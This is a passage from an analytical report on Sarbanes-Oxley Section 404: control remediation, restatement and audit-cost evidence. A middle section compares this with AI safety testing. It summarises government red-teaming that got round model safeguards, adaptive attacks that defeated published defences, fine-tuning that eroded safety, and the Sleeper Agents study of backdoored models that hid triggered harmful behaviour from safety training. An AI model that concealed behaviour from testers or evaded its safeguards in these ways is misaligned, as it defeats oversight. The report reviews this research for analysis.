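More recently, KPMG counted 740 companies that reported material weaknesses in its studies for 2021 to 2025. Of these, 269 (36%) reported them in more than one year, and 112 in at least three, though not necessarily the same weakness each time. The share that eventually reports weaknesses in more than one year will probably be higher than 36%, because the studies don't cover later years for companies that first reported one in 2025.

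Some repairs never appear in these figures because companies made them before their first report. *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Work* (Rittenberg and Miller, 2005) surveyed 171 internal auditors in late 2004, after most companies had evaluated their controls but before outside auditors had finished testing. The respondents described companies restoring basic controls, such as separation of duties and regular reconciliations, that had lapsed when the companies cut staff or merged operations. The respondents had reason to praise work they had helped to do, and Miller was a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte. But if even part of their account is right, the mandate led companies to repair weaknesses that were never disclosed to investors.

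### Which companies repair faster

In Goh's study, companies with weaknesses in company-wide controls, such as poor leadership or overall reporting processes, took longer to repair them than companies with a problem in one account. Companies with foreign operations were also slower, and more profitable companies were faster. Companies that appointed an experienced new finance chief within a year of finding the weakness tended to repair it sooner.

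Companies tended to repair weaknesses faster when they had larger audit committees, more independent boards, or audit committee members who had run companies or supervised finance staff. Members' accounting experience made no clear difference. Goh suggests that the ability to supervise a repair may matter more than technical knowledge. This makes sense if the main obstacle is getting managers to spend time and money on something that brings in no sales.

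However, Goh measured these boards at the end of the repair period. A company might have appointed better directors as part of the same clean-up that fixed its controls, so those directors may not have caused the repairs. Resources seem to predict repair more reliably. *The impact of Sarbanes-Oxley on internal control remediation*, which compares filings for 2004 and 2005, also links repair to profitability, as well as to company size.

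### Whether the accounts improve and the repair lasts

The best evidence that repairs matter comes from *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* (Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2007), which examined accruals, the entries for money not yet received or paid. When an auditor confirmed that a company had repaired its controls, its accruals became more reliable relative to those of companies that had made no repair.

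Skaife and colleagues also found that when a company's audit opinion changed from one year to the next, the quality of its accruals changed accordingly. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from something else, such as a new finance chief or a recovering business. Before the repair, companies with weak controls had unusually large accruals, some raising profits and some lowering them. That looks more like carelessness than fraud, so the study is better evidence that repairs prevent honest mistakes than that they restrain dishonest executives.

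Delay in repairing weaknesses appears to do harm. In *Material weakness remediation and earnings quality*, Bedard, Hoitash and colleagues (2012) found that repair rates varied by type of weakness. Regardless of type, weaknesses that remained after two years were associated with an increase in abnormal accruals, the part of accruals that a company's ordinary business does not explain.

Companies should not necessarily declare a repair as soon as they can. In *The Role of Timing and Management's Remediation Actions in Preventing Failed Remediation*, Imdieke (2022) studied why some repairs fail. The project began when Imdieke noticed cases in which a company reported a weakness in its inventory controls, announced a repair, and restated its accounts a year later because of the same problem. According to *Time is on management's side, study shows*, from Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business,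 Imdieke used filings from 2004 to 2018 and found that repairs declared in under a year were significantly more likely to fail later. Repairs were less likely to fail when companies took more separate actions to fix the problem.

A repaired control that is still faulty is much more likely to pass testing if the company introduces it late in the year, because there are fewer results to test. Suppose a new monthly control still fails one time in ten. If it starts in October, it operates three times before the year ends, and the chance that all three results are clean is 0.9³, or 73%. Over a full year, the chance of twelve clean results is 28%.

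Managers can also stop disclosing a material weakness without fixing it. Imdieke points out that a small change may be enough to downgrade the weakness to a lesser deficiency, which the company need not publish, and that the study cannot rule this out. The disappearance of a weakness from the annual report is therefore only moderate evidence that it was repaired, even when an auditor agrees.

### Pricing the weaknesses nobody repaired

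A company cannot be expected to repair a weakness that its managers have missed or will not admit. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) tried to estimate the cost of such weaknesses at companies exempt from the control audit between 2007 and 2014.

Researchers could not observe undisclosed weaknesses, so they had to infer them. The SEC cites their study as evidence that researchers can partly predict which weaknesses auditors will find beyond those managers report. Useful predictors include losses, past restatements, late filings and institutional ownership. An exempt company with several warning signs would be suspect if it still declared its controls effective.

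On this basis, about 9.3% of the exempt companies that reported effective controls actually had ineffective ones, according to Free Writings, a law firm's blog. The rate under 404(b) was 5.8%. Ge and colleagues then put a price on the exemption:

- **$388 million saved in audit fees.** They compared how fees grew at exempt and covered companies.
- **$719 million in lower operating performance.** They followed the later earnings of suspected companies and attributed the shortfall to weaknesses that nobody had repaired.
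- **$935 million in delayed market decline.** The suspected companies' shares later fell, and Ge and colleagues estimated how much of the fall would have come sooner if investors had known about the weaknesses.

Free Writings describes the sample as 5,302 exempt firms, but the $388 million fee saving fits 5,302 company-years much better, counting each company once for every year it appears. That is about $73,000 per company-year, a believable saving for a small company. If $73,000 were one company's total saving over eight years, the control audit would have cost only about $9,000 a year. So the 9.3% is probably a share of annual reports, and a company that misreported for five years could count five times.

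The comparison seems to show that the exemption cost shareholders more than it saved them, but there are reasons to be cautious. The $719 million estimate is based on companies suspected of having weak controls, since nobody audited their controls to check. Past losses are one of the signs used to identify these companies, and companies that have lost money often continue to do badly for reasons unrelated to their controls. Unless the estimate fully allows for this, it includes some damage that weak controls didn't cause.

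An audit requirement would also have prevented only about 38% of the misreporting, lowering the rate from 9.3% to 5.8%. If the $719 million loss covers all suspected companies, the requirement would have saved about $270 million, which is less than the fees. If the figure covers only the misreporting that an audit would have prevented, the loss is nearly twice the fees.

The $935 million loss should not simply be added to the $719 million loss. A delayed fall in the share price hurts people who buy before the bad news but helps those who sell to them, so much of the $935 million is a transfer between investors. The fall may also partly reflect the poor earnings already counted in the $719 million. The fee savings, meanwhile, understate what exempt companies saved, because they leave out staff time.

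These assumptions have less effect on who bears the cost. As Ge and colleagues point out, shareholders of every exempt company gain from lower fees, while the losses fall on shareholders of the few that misreport. Later evidence is more favourable to exemption. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that the SEC exempted in 2020 with companies just above the revenue limit and found no sign that the exempt companies' controls got worse. Those companies have little revenue to misstate, so the result may not apply to the earlier group. Ge and colleagues plausibly argue that unrepaired weaknesses are expensive, but their totals are too uncertain to show whether the audit is worth its cost.

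### Companies that disclosed for years

In January 2019 the SEC announced settlements with four companies that had disclosed material weaknesses year after year (SEC 2019). None admitted or denied the findings.

| Company | Years of disclosed weaknesses | When it reported effective controls | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grupo Simec | 10 (2008 to 2017) | Still repairing in January 2019 | $200,000 |
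| Lifeway Foods | 9 (2007 to 2015) | End of 2017 | $100,000 |
| CytoDyn | 9 (2008 to 2016) | May 2017 | $35,000 |
| Digital Turbine | 7 (2011 to 2017) | March 2018 | $100,000 |

CytoDyn had printed nearly the same paragraph in its annual report for nine years. Lifeway announced three restatements, and Audit Analytics' *SEC Enforcement Targets Ineffective Controls* notes that each involved manufacturing costs, cost of goods sold or inventory, areas closely related to the weaknesses Lifeway had been disclosing. Even after SEC staff contacted them, three of the companies took months or years to fix their weaknesses, and Grupo Simec had still not finished when the SEC announced the settlements.

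Section 404 requires companies to report honestly on their controls, but not to repair the weaknesses they report. "Disclosure of material weaknesses is not enough without meaningful remediation," said Melissa Hodgman of the SEC's enforcement division. To act on that view, the SEC relied partly on a separate provision of securities law that requires companies to maintain adequate accounting controls. A company could violate that provision even if its Section 404 report was honest.

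These were extreme cases. Audit Analytics found that fewer than 10% of companies with any adverse management report between 2007 and 2018 had seven or more. The SEC also rarely brings a case over controls alone, without an accounting error or fraud. The penalties were small, too. Grupo Simec, a steelmaker with $1.7 billion in revenue, was fined $200,000, or about one dollar for every $8,500 of revenue. A fine that small would hardly have led a company to make repairs it considered expensive.

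Grupo Simec's auditors had given it ten adverse opinions since 2007. The auditors did their job and investors were told, but the weaknesses remained, which suggests that an outside auditor is not enough to get them repaired.

Adverse reports have become common among small companies. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022) shows that 40.4% of companies in the smallest class reported ineffective controls in 2021, compared with 5.3% in the largest. When two in five similar companies make the same admission, embarrassment is unlikely to push managers to make repairs. Investors still get a warning, so this is not strictly theatre, but the reports no longer do much to improve the controls.

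### Repairs after government tests of AI

The best-documented repairs of AI systems after government tests are from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

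Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some of them by changing its software and retraining the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic went further after one test, restructuring part of its safeguards because blocking only the successful attack would have left similar attacks possible.

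Both accounts come from the developers, who chose what to publish. They show that outside tests can lead to real repairs, but they do not include the total number of faults found, so there is no repair rate to compare with Goh's.

Some evidence suggests that successive models became harder to misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second. That improvement would stop many casual attackers, but the institute had still found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Under Section 404, one material weakness makes the opinion adverse, so none of these systems would have passed by that standard.

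The tighter cybersecurity safeguards that OpenAI introduced with GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to judge, because the institute had run its Zero Energy test with the safeguards off.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a procedure

The software company can repair its contract check by rewriting an instruction and training one manager. Anyone can read the new instruction, and it won't change how the warehouse counts stock. Some faults in AI products are like this. Engineers could fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent quickly by changing the software around the model.

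A fault in an AI model itself is hard to repair because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than on written instructions, and engineers usually cannot identify the numbers responsible. Instead, they train the model further on examples of what it should do and hope that it behaves correctly in other cases too. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still answer one that is worded slightly differently, or may start refusing a nurse's ordinary question about drug doses.

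Developers can instead put a separate filter around the model, much like having a second person check the manager's approvals. A filter is easier to replace and test, but the model still has the dangerous ability. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, also cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

Repairs that look successful can fail against new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. Developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time. As with Imdieke's failed repairs, people had declared success after too narrow a test.

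A repair also may not last. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training to customise a model could weaken its safeguards, even when the new data were harmless and the customer meant no harm. A business that adapts a repaired model for its own use may therefore undo the repair without noticing.

Training can even hide a fault from the people testing for it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave models a harmful behaviour that appeared only after a particular cue, then tried to remove it with standard safety training. The behaviour persisted in the largest models. Training against examples of the behaviour taught models to recognise the cue more precisely, so they looked safe when it was absent. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment does not show how often such faults arise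 naturally.

Testers who recheck a repaired model should therefore try new attacks, check that old faults have not returned, and make sure the model still answers legitimate requests. They should also repeat these tests after each significant update.

### When testers find faults faster than anyone can fix them

Ordinary software offers an example of testing expanding faster than repair, because AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other organisations' software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

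The fixed flaws are about 4% of the total. That figure is not comparable with the 72% of companies that repaired their controls in Goh's study, because many of the reports may be recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. The flaws are also in conventional programs, not AI models. But a person must confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else, and Anthropic's models can report flaws much faster than maintainers can do that work.

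## Whether misstatements and fraud fell

Restatements became much rarer after 2006, but that alone does not show that Section 404 made accounts more accurate. The best early evidence suggests that companies reported their profits more cautiously once they had to comply. Later studies of small companies found no sign that the auditor's check reduced misstatements. For the largest companies there is little causal evidence either way, because almost all have had the check since 2004 and researchers have no comparison group.

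### Why restatements can rise when accounts improve

Restatements by public companies fell from a peak of 1,788 in 2006 to 479 in 2024, according to Cunningham's testimony. A company that finds a material error in its old accounts must announce that investors can no longer rely on them, but it can correct a smaller error in its next regular report. Corrections of material errors, called "Big R" restatements, fell from 61% of all restatements in 2005 to 35% in 2012, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Share prices dropped by an average of 2.3% after Big R restatements and 0.6% after the others. From 2005 to 2024, about 3% of companies a year had a Big R restatement, according to the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025).

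None of these counts shows how many accounts were wrong, because a misstatement leads to a restatement only if somebody discovers it:

restatement rate = misstatement rate × share of misstatements discovered

Suppose 100 companies publish materially wrong accounts and 30% of the errors are discovered, so 30 companies restate. A mandate then cuts the number of wrong accounts to 80 but raises the share discovered to 50%, so 40 companies restate. Restatements have risen by a third even though misstatements have fallen by a fifth.

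This probably happened after 2002. Hamilton (2008), summarising a study for the US Treasury, reports that the new attention to controls appears to have increased the number of restatements companies announced from 2003 to 2005. Discovery also seems to depend on who the auditor is. In the PCAOB's figures, 29% of companies with a Big R restatement had changed auditor in the previous year, compared with 11% of companies generally. A new auditor may notice what the old one missed, although a dispute over the accounts can also make a company change its auditor.

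The later decline is just as ambiguous. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) reports that some observers attributed it to a belief that the SEC had relaxed its standards in 2008 on which errors require a restatement. The Center for Audit Quality thought the decline after 2013 might reflect better reporting or a change in how regulators and markets behaved, according to Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends*. Restatements can also jump for reasons unrelated to controls. In April 2021, SEC staff issued a statement on a technical question affecting special purpose acquisition companies, shells that list on the stock market to buy a private business. Restatements by the SEC's smallest class of companies rose 451% that year to 1,136, mostly because of these shells, according to *Restatements* (2025).

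Even a reliable count of misstatements would not show whether the Act caused any change. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that financial reporting appears to have improved after the Act, but that research on the cause is weak. The Act reached nearly every large US company at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in that period. Stock exchanges also changed their own rules, and investors may have become more watchful after the scandals.

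One study in their review found that companies' manipulation of accruals rose steadily from 1987 to 2002 and then declined. But companies partly replaced it by changing real decisions to manage profits, such as cutting discretionary spending. An executive who postpones research to hit a profit target has not misstated anything, so accounts can become more accurate while the pressure to hit targets remains.

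### Companies just above and just below $75 million

Companies that need a control audit are mostly larger and older than those that don't, so researchers get a fairer comparison by looking only at companies near the size cutoff. A company with $80 million of shares held by outside investors is much like one with $70 million, but in 2004 only the larger one had to comply with Section 404.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared US companies just above and just below this $75 million boundary, and foreign companies around a similar one. According to Coates and Srinivasan, the US companies just above the boundary had significantly lower accruals in 2004 than those just below. Iliev interpreted this as more conservative reporting, meaning that companies were slower to count income they had not yet received.

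This is good evidence that Section 404 changed what companies reported. Companies above the threshold also had to file sooner, but it is hard to see why that would make them more cautious. The evidence that their accounts became more accurate is weaker, because a lower profit figure isn't necessarily more accurate, and an auditor who fears blame may prefer caution to accuracy.

The US comparison also can't separate the effect of the auditor's check from that of the managers' own assessment, because companies just below the size threshold had to do neither until late 2007. The SEC noted this limit in its *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020). Iliev therefore measured their combined effect in the first year, when auditors were working under the more demanding AS 2.

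McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited returned to the same boundary with a longer study, which they describe on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They took companies with a public float between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Some companies below the line choose to have a control audit, so crossing it raises the chance of an audit without deciding it. The researchers allowed for this with a "fuzzy" discontinuity design, which in its simplest form is:

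effect of the audit = jump in the outcome at $75 million ÷ jump in the share of companies audited

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of companies just below the line have an audit and 80% of those just above it do, and that the restatement rate is 0.7 percentage points lower just above the line. The audit then appears to lower the restatement rate by one percentage point (0.7 divided by 0.70), because audit status changes at the line for only 70 in every 100 companies.

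McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the audit reduced restatements or abnormal accruals. They also found no evidence that weaknesses disclosed by audited companies predicted later restatements better than weaknesses that managers disclosed on their own.

This is compatible with Iliev's result, since Iliev studied the first year of the mandate and the later study covered twelve years, most of them after the PCAOB had relaxed its standard. Schroeder and Shepardson also found that control audits had an early benefit, which faded after 2007.

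Both studies are weakened because some companies appear to keep their float just under $75 million to avoid the rule. If those companies have unusually poor controls, the group below the threshold will look worse than it should, and the audit will look more useful than it is. That would make the later study's failure to find a benefit more striking. But if the companies avoiding the rule have sound accounts and just don't want to pay for the audit, it will look less useful than it is.

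### Comparing changes over time

Holder, Karim and Robin (2013), in *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?*, allowed for the difference in size in another way. They compared how much reporting quality changed in each group after the Act, a method called difference in differences:

effect = change at covered companies − change at exempt companies

The subtraction removes any constant gap in reliability between small companies' accounts and those of larger ones. Holder and colleagues measured the quality of accounts mainly through accruals and signs of earnings management. Quality deteriorated significantly at the exempt companies but not at the covered ones, and the result was the same when they compared the exempt companies with only the smaller covered ones. They concluded that Congress may have acted too early in making the exemption permanent in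 2010.

However, the accounts of covered companies stayed about the same, while those of exempt companies got worse. This is odd, because if control audits improved accounts, one would expect covered companies to get better and exempt companies to stay about the same. Crediting the mandate means assuming that covered companies would have got worse too without it. That is possible, but anything that hurt very small companies in particular, such as a shortage of credit, could have produced the same figures.

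Coates and Srinivasan describe two comparisons that avoid some of these difficulties. In the first, analysts' forecasts became more accurate for European companies listed in the United States than for similar European companies that were not. The improvement came only after 2006, when foreign companies had to start complying with Section 404, so other parts of the Act are less likely to have caused it. In the second, after rules in the early 1990s made US banks report on their internal controls, the money banks set aside for bad loans corresponded more closely to the loans they wrote off. These results are the best support for the view that control reporting can make accounts more accurate, but neither isolates the auditor's contribution.

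### What restatement rates show

Official studies have mostly relied on simpler comparisons. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study how to reduce the burden of Section 404(b) on companies with a public float between $75 million and $250 million (Posner, *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float*, 2011). The SEC's staff reported the next year that companies with a control audit generally restated less often than those without one (Corporate Compliance Insights, *The ABCs of Sarbanes-Oxley 404*).

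The staff did not find "any specific evidence" that the savings from a new exemption would justify the loss of investor protection, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *CAQ Alert 2011-11* (2011). This conclusion put the burden of proof on supporters of the exemption, which is defensible for a regulator, but it doesn't measure what the audits achieved.

GAO counted 6,436 restatements by 4,536 companies from 2005 to 2011. In every year except 2005, exempt companies restated at a higher rate than covered ones, but the gap was modest. Exempt companies made up 60% of all companies and almost 64% of those restating, so they were roughly a fifth more likely to restate than covered companies.

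GAO also compared exempt companies that volunteered for a control audit with those that did not. On average, 7.5% of the volunteers restated their accounts each year, compared with 8.9% of the others. Companies confident in their accounts have less to fear from an audit, so the volunteers may have been more reliable from the start. By 2011 the gap had almost disappeared, with 7.7% of volunteers and 7.6% of the others restating.

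The SEC has twice calculated the share of companies that made material restatements, grouped by the year of the misstated accounts. GAO reproduced the earlier figures in 2025, and the later ones are in the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026).

| Type of company | Control audit required? | Average for 2014 to 2016 | Average for 2021 to 2023 |
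|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies and, since 2020, some with low revenue | No | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Mid-sized companies ("accelerated filers") | Yes | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Companies with a float of $700 million or more ("large accelerated filers") | Yes | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% | 14.7% |

From 2014 to 2016, small exempt companies restated slightly less often than mid-sized audited ones. The two audited groups differed much more from each other, and the audit requirement cannot explain that difference because both had to meet it. Company size probably matters more. Emerging growth companies have the highest restatement rates, but they are also the youngest, and shell companies pushed their 2021 rate up to 31.4%. Their 2023 rate was 7.9%, although it may rise as more errors are found.

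Companies with similar restatement rates could also have different misstatement rates. Suppose mid-sized companies discover half of the material errors in their accounts, but small, exempt companies discover only 30%. Restatement rates of 2.7% and 2.5% would then imply that 5.4% of mid-sized companies and 8.3% of small ones had published wrong accounts. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, and SEC officials warned GAO in 2013 that they could differ between the two groups.

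The SEC's 2026 figures suggest that reported weaknesses are only loosely connected to known errors. In 2023, 43.0% of the smallest class of companies reported ineffective controls, compared with 17.8% of mid-sized ones, but the two groups had similar restatement rates. Either many of the small companies' weaknesses do little damage, or many of their errors are never discovered. The first explanation is plausible because, according to the SEC, companies with little or no revenue are common in the smallest class and restate less often.

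GAO's 2025 sample of 100 restatements provides limited evidence about the effect of audits. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 covered companies (59%). With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce that gap. The sample also can't show how often exempt companies misstate their accounts, because it includes only companies that restated.

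### When the SEC removed the audit

The 2020 exemption offers the clearest test of the auditor's check, because companies with revenue under $100 million could stop having an auditor check their controls but still had to assess those controls themselves. McCallen and colleagues compared these companies with others just over the limit. Few of the exempt companies had kept the auditor's check voluntarily, so the exemption did change what they did, but misstatements, abnormal accruals and material weaknesses showed no sign of increasing.

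If the audits had been preventing many errors, at least one of these measures should have got worse. None did, for several possible reasons.

The most obvious explanation is low revenue. A biotechnology company that has never sold a drug cannot record a sale in the wrong year. The SEC cites a study by Lewis and White, who found that young biotechnology companies without the audit restated less often than earlier ones that had it, and attributed this to their simple accounts and lack of product revenue. But McCallen and colleagues compared companies near the revenue limit, and a company with $90 million in revenue has many sales it could misstate. Low revenue is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the result applies to large companies than to doubt it for the companies studied.

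The follow-up was also short, since the latest version of the study dates from November 2024, less than five years after the exemption. Errors can take years to surface, and the SEC left 2024 out of its restatement figures for this reason. A delay could hide an increase in misstatements, but abnormal accruals appear in the accounts straight away, and those did not increase either.

A third possibility is that the companies had already built good controls while they were subject to the audit. Staff who have been taught over several years to check contracts don't forget how when the auditor stops testing. The SEC similarly expects any effects of its new proposal on controls to be gradual. If so, ending an audit could do little harm at first even though introducing it had done good.

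Fourth, the study could not detect a small effect. Suppose 4% of companies misstate their accounts with an audit and 5% without one. Researchers making a simple comparison would need about 6,700 annual reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but the US market has only about 6,000 reporting companies. Several years of data help, but researchers could still miss a moderate benefit.

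These explanations weaken the result but don't overturn it. The same researchers found no benefit at the $75 million boundary over twelve years, which neither short follow-up nor controls left over from earlier audits explains. On that blog they also cite Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, who found lower reporting quality at companies with the audit. So the evidence is against the auditor's check greatly improving accuracy at small companies, though it may have a small effect.

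### Fraud is too rare for most of these methods

Only 7% of material restatements from 2013 to 2022 involved fraud, according to Center for Audit Quality figures cited by GAO. Another study in GAO's review found 312 cases of fraud among 18,797 restatements of all kinds over 25 years, or less than 2%.

If 5% of companies make a material restatement each year and 7% of those restatements involve fraud, only about 3.5 companies in 1,000 have a known fraud in any year. Even if control audits halved that rate, researchers would need about 13,400 annual reports from companies with the audits, and as many from companies without them, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Studies of small companies near the size cutoff for the audits are therefore too small to show whether the audits deter fraud.

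Coates and Srinivasan report some encouraging signs. In one study they reviewed, the share of corporate frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% before the Act to 24% afterwards. Shareholder lawsuits increased from 2002 to 2004 and then returned to their earlier level, and settlements fell sharply from 2007. Coates and Srinivasan think this fits a decline in misconduct after the scandals. The evidence does not show whether any decline came from the prosecutions, tougher boards, the rules that made chief executives certify their accounts, or Section 404.

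Donelson and colleagues found a link between adverse control opinions and later fraud. This shows that the audits help to identify riskier companies, but not that they make those companies safer.

### Compliance and accuracy

In 2025 testimony, Cunningham summed up the sceptical view as "Compliance ≠ Accuracy", meaning that a company's accounts can be correct despite weak controls or wrong despite strong ones. Cunningham argues that restatements remain common two decades after the Act, and that the attention to controls may have caused some errors because auditors who must document every control have less time for the difficult accounting judgements that often lead to restatements.

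The testimony also cites Center for Audit Quality data as evidence that the warnings come too late. From 2013 to 2022, only 8 to 26% of the control reports that preceded a material restatement mentioned the relevant problem, while 50 to 60% did so afterwards.

The accounting firms EY and Deloitte, as Cunningham acknowledges, defend the audits on the grounds that they find weaknesses an ordinary audit of the accounts may miss. Two other firms told GAO that independently audited controls contribute to reliable reporting. All four firms earn fees from this work, but several members of audit committees, whose companies pay for it, also said that the auditor's attestation brought rigour and discipline.

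Cunningham is right that good controls do not guarantee correct accounts, but the case for Section 404 does not require that guarantee. A control that cuts the chance of a material error from 6% to 3% is worth having, even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy. The restatement figures also give little support to the sceptics' view. Restatements in 2024 were up 10% on the previous year but down 73% from the peak. The number of public companies has fallen by about 38% since the Act, according to Cunningham's own figures, which is too little to explain the drop in restatements.

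The late warnings are a stronger argument. They show that control reports often fail to give early warning, but the audits may still prevent some misstatements, because a company that fixes a weakness in time leaves no restatement to study. Cunningham also concedes that the Act's greatest success may have been reducing earnings management, citing the finding of lower accruals just above the boundary.

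The SEC weighed this evidence in May 2026, when it proposed ending the audit requirement for about 60% of the companies that still have it. In discussing the proposal's possible drawbacks, the SEC first cites research that supports the audits. The 2011 staff study concluded that auditors' tests had led companies to disclose weaknesses that managers had not reported. Other studies link ineffective controls to more restatements, lower earnings quality, more fraud, more insider trading and less accurate analyst forecasts. The SEC contrasts this research with the 2020 exemption study by McCallen and colleagues.

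Most of the studies in that list show that weak controls are associated with bad outcomes, but fewer show that an auditor's test makes weak controls stronger. Supporters of the mandate need evidence for both, and there is little evidence for the second at small companies.

The SEC also warns that much of the research dates from soon after the mandate began and may not predict the effects of an exemption now. Auditors have since gained experience and better technology, and newer standards require them to consider a company's controls even when they give no opinion on those controls. The SEC thinks these changes may have reduced both the extra cost and the extra benefit of a control audit.

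The affected companies are also larger than those in most of the studies and more closely watched by analysts and large investors, so the SEC expects fewer hidden weaknesses. But it acknowledges that this expectation may underestimate the harm, because years of audits may partly explain why their controls are good. An error at a large company can also cost investors far more. The proposal would therefore extend the exemption to the companies on which existing studies provide the least evidence.

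### What a similar study of AI testing would need

To repeat this research for AI, researchers would first need a count of harmful failures that does not depend on the tests being judged. If a law requires more red-teaming and researchers count the faults that red-teamers find, the law will seem to make AI more dangerous. If they count only the models that pass, developers can improve the figures by choosing easier tests. Restatements, the equivalent count for Section 404, are imperfect because auditors help discover them, but investors, regulators and new managers discover them too.

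The sources of AI incident data available in 2026 all have serious gaps:

- **Public databases.** The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collect cases largely from news coverage. They capture failures that journalists notice, so a false tip to a police website may appear while a quiet theft of data does not.
- **Developers' own reports.** These counts depend on how hard a developer looks, as Anthropic's late discovery of a fourth break-in shows.
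- **Reports to governments.** Incident reports to California and the EU's AI Office are confidential, and California's anonymised summaries will not let researchers match an incident to the developer's earlier tests.

None of these sources reliably shows how much people used each system. Ten incidents in a million uses is a much higher rate than ten in a billion, just as ten restatements mean more among 100 companies than among 10,000. The databases also lack a common definition of a serious failure. California's law mainly aims to prevent catastrophes that should be so rare that a count of zero would be likely with or without it.

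A study would also need similar developers that the law does not cover. Iliev could compare many companies near the $75 million threshold, but only a handful of AI developers are anywhere near California's limits on revenue and computing. Those few also differ in their products, customers and staff skill, so a single bad incident at one of them could decide the result.

Europe's rules for high-risk AI systems may offer a better opportunity. Many companies sell software for ranking job applicants. From December 2027, new products must meet requirements that don't apply to older products left unchanged. Researchers could send matched fictional applications to employers using each kind of product and record how often the software treats equally qualified people differently. Employers and vendors would not control that measure. Vendors could rush weak products onto the market before the deadline,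 which would make the rules look more effective than they were. Researchers would therefore need to start collecting results well before then.

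## What compliance costs and how companies stay outside the rules

In the late 2000s, companies whose controls were audited spent an average of about $1.4 million a year on Section 404, and auditors received nearly half of it. The cost grows more slowly than the company does, so small companies spend more relative to their size. Some companies stayed small to avoid the audit, and few exempt companies choose to buy one. Thresholds in AI laws could lead to similar behaviour. But New York City's rule on hiring software shows that a company may be able to avoid a law without changing its size or product if it can decide for itself that the law does not apply.

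### Where the money goes

*Economic Effects of SOX Section 404 Compliance* (Alexander, Bauguess and colleagues, 2013) used a survey of company insiders conducted in 2008 and 2009. The average company spent $676,000 on audit fees, $434,000 on its own staff's time, $208,000 on consultants and $83,000 on other costs such as software and travel. An exemption from 404(b) mainly reduces audit fees. Managers still have to assess the controls themselves, so much of the other $725,000 would remain.

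The figure for audit fees is not very reliable, because auditors rarely bill separately for work on controls. When an auditor checks 25 sales contracts, the same work supports the opinion on the company's controls and the opinion on its revenue, so there is no correct way to split the cost between them. GAO points out that internal costs are also hard to separate, because accounting software that helps a company comply also helps it run the business.

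Researchers therefore measure how much a company's total audit fees change when it starts to need a control audit. GAO followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. The median increase was $80,000 the year before, when some companies were already paying auditors for a trial run, and $47,000 the year after. GAO also found that covered companies paid 19% more than exempt ones after adjusting for revenue. It warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

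Other estimates vary widely. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*, put the increase in audit fees at 8.8%, or about $100,000 a year, somewhat more than the saving Ge and colleagues found at small companies. In 2019 the SEC estimated the total cost of the auditor's attestation at $210,000 per company. An earlier survey by its staff put the first-year cost at $759,000, including consultants, staff time and some one-off start-up costs.

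These figures are also imperfect guides to what a company would save if it became exempt. A company facing its first control audit has to pay to document procedures that nobody had written down, and it can't recover that money by dropping the audit ten years later.

### Why small companies pay proportionately more

Some compliance work is nearly the same for companies of any size. A walkthrough takes about as long for a $10,000 sale as for a $10 million one. A larger company doesn't need a proportionally larger sample either. If a control operates thousands of times a year, 25 randomly chosen cases give about the same statistical assurance for 2,000 contracts as for 200,000.

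If compliance has a fixed cost *F* and a further cost *v* for each dollar of revenue *R*, the burden as a share of revenue is:

(*F* + *vR*) ÷ *R* = *F* ÷ *R* + *v*

Suppose the fixed cost of compliance, *F*, is $200,000 and the variable cost, *v*, is a hundredth of a cent per dollar of revenue. A company with $20 million in revenue pays about 1% of its revenue to comply, while a company with $2 billion pays 0.02%.

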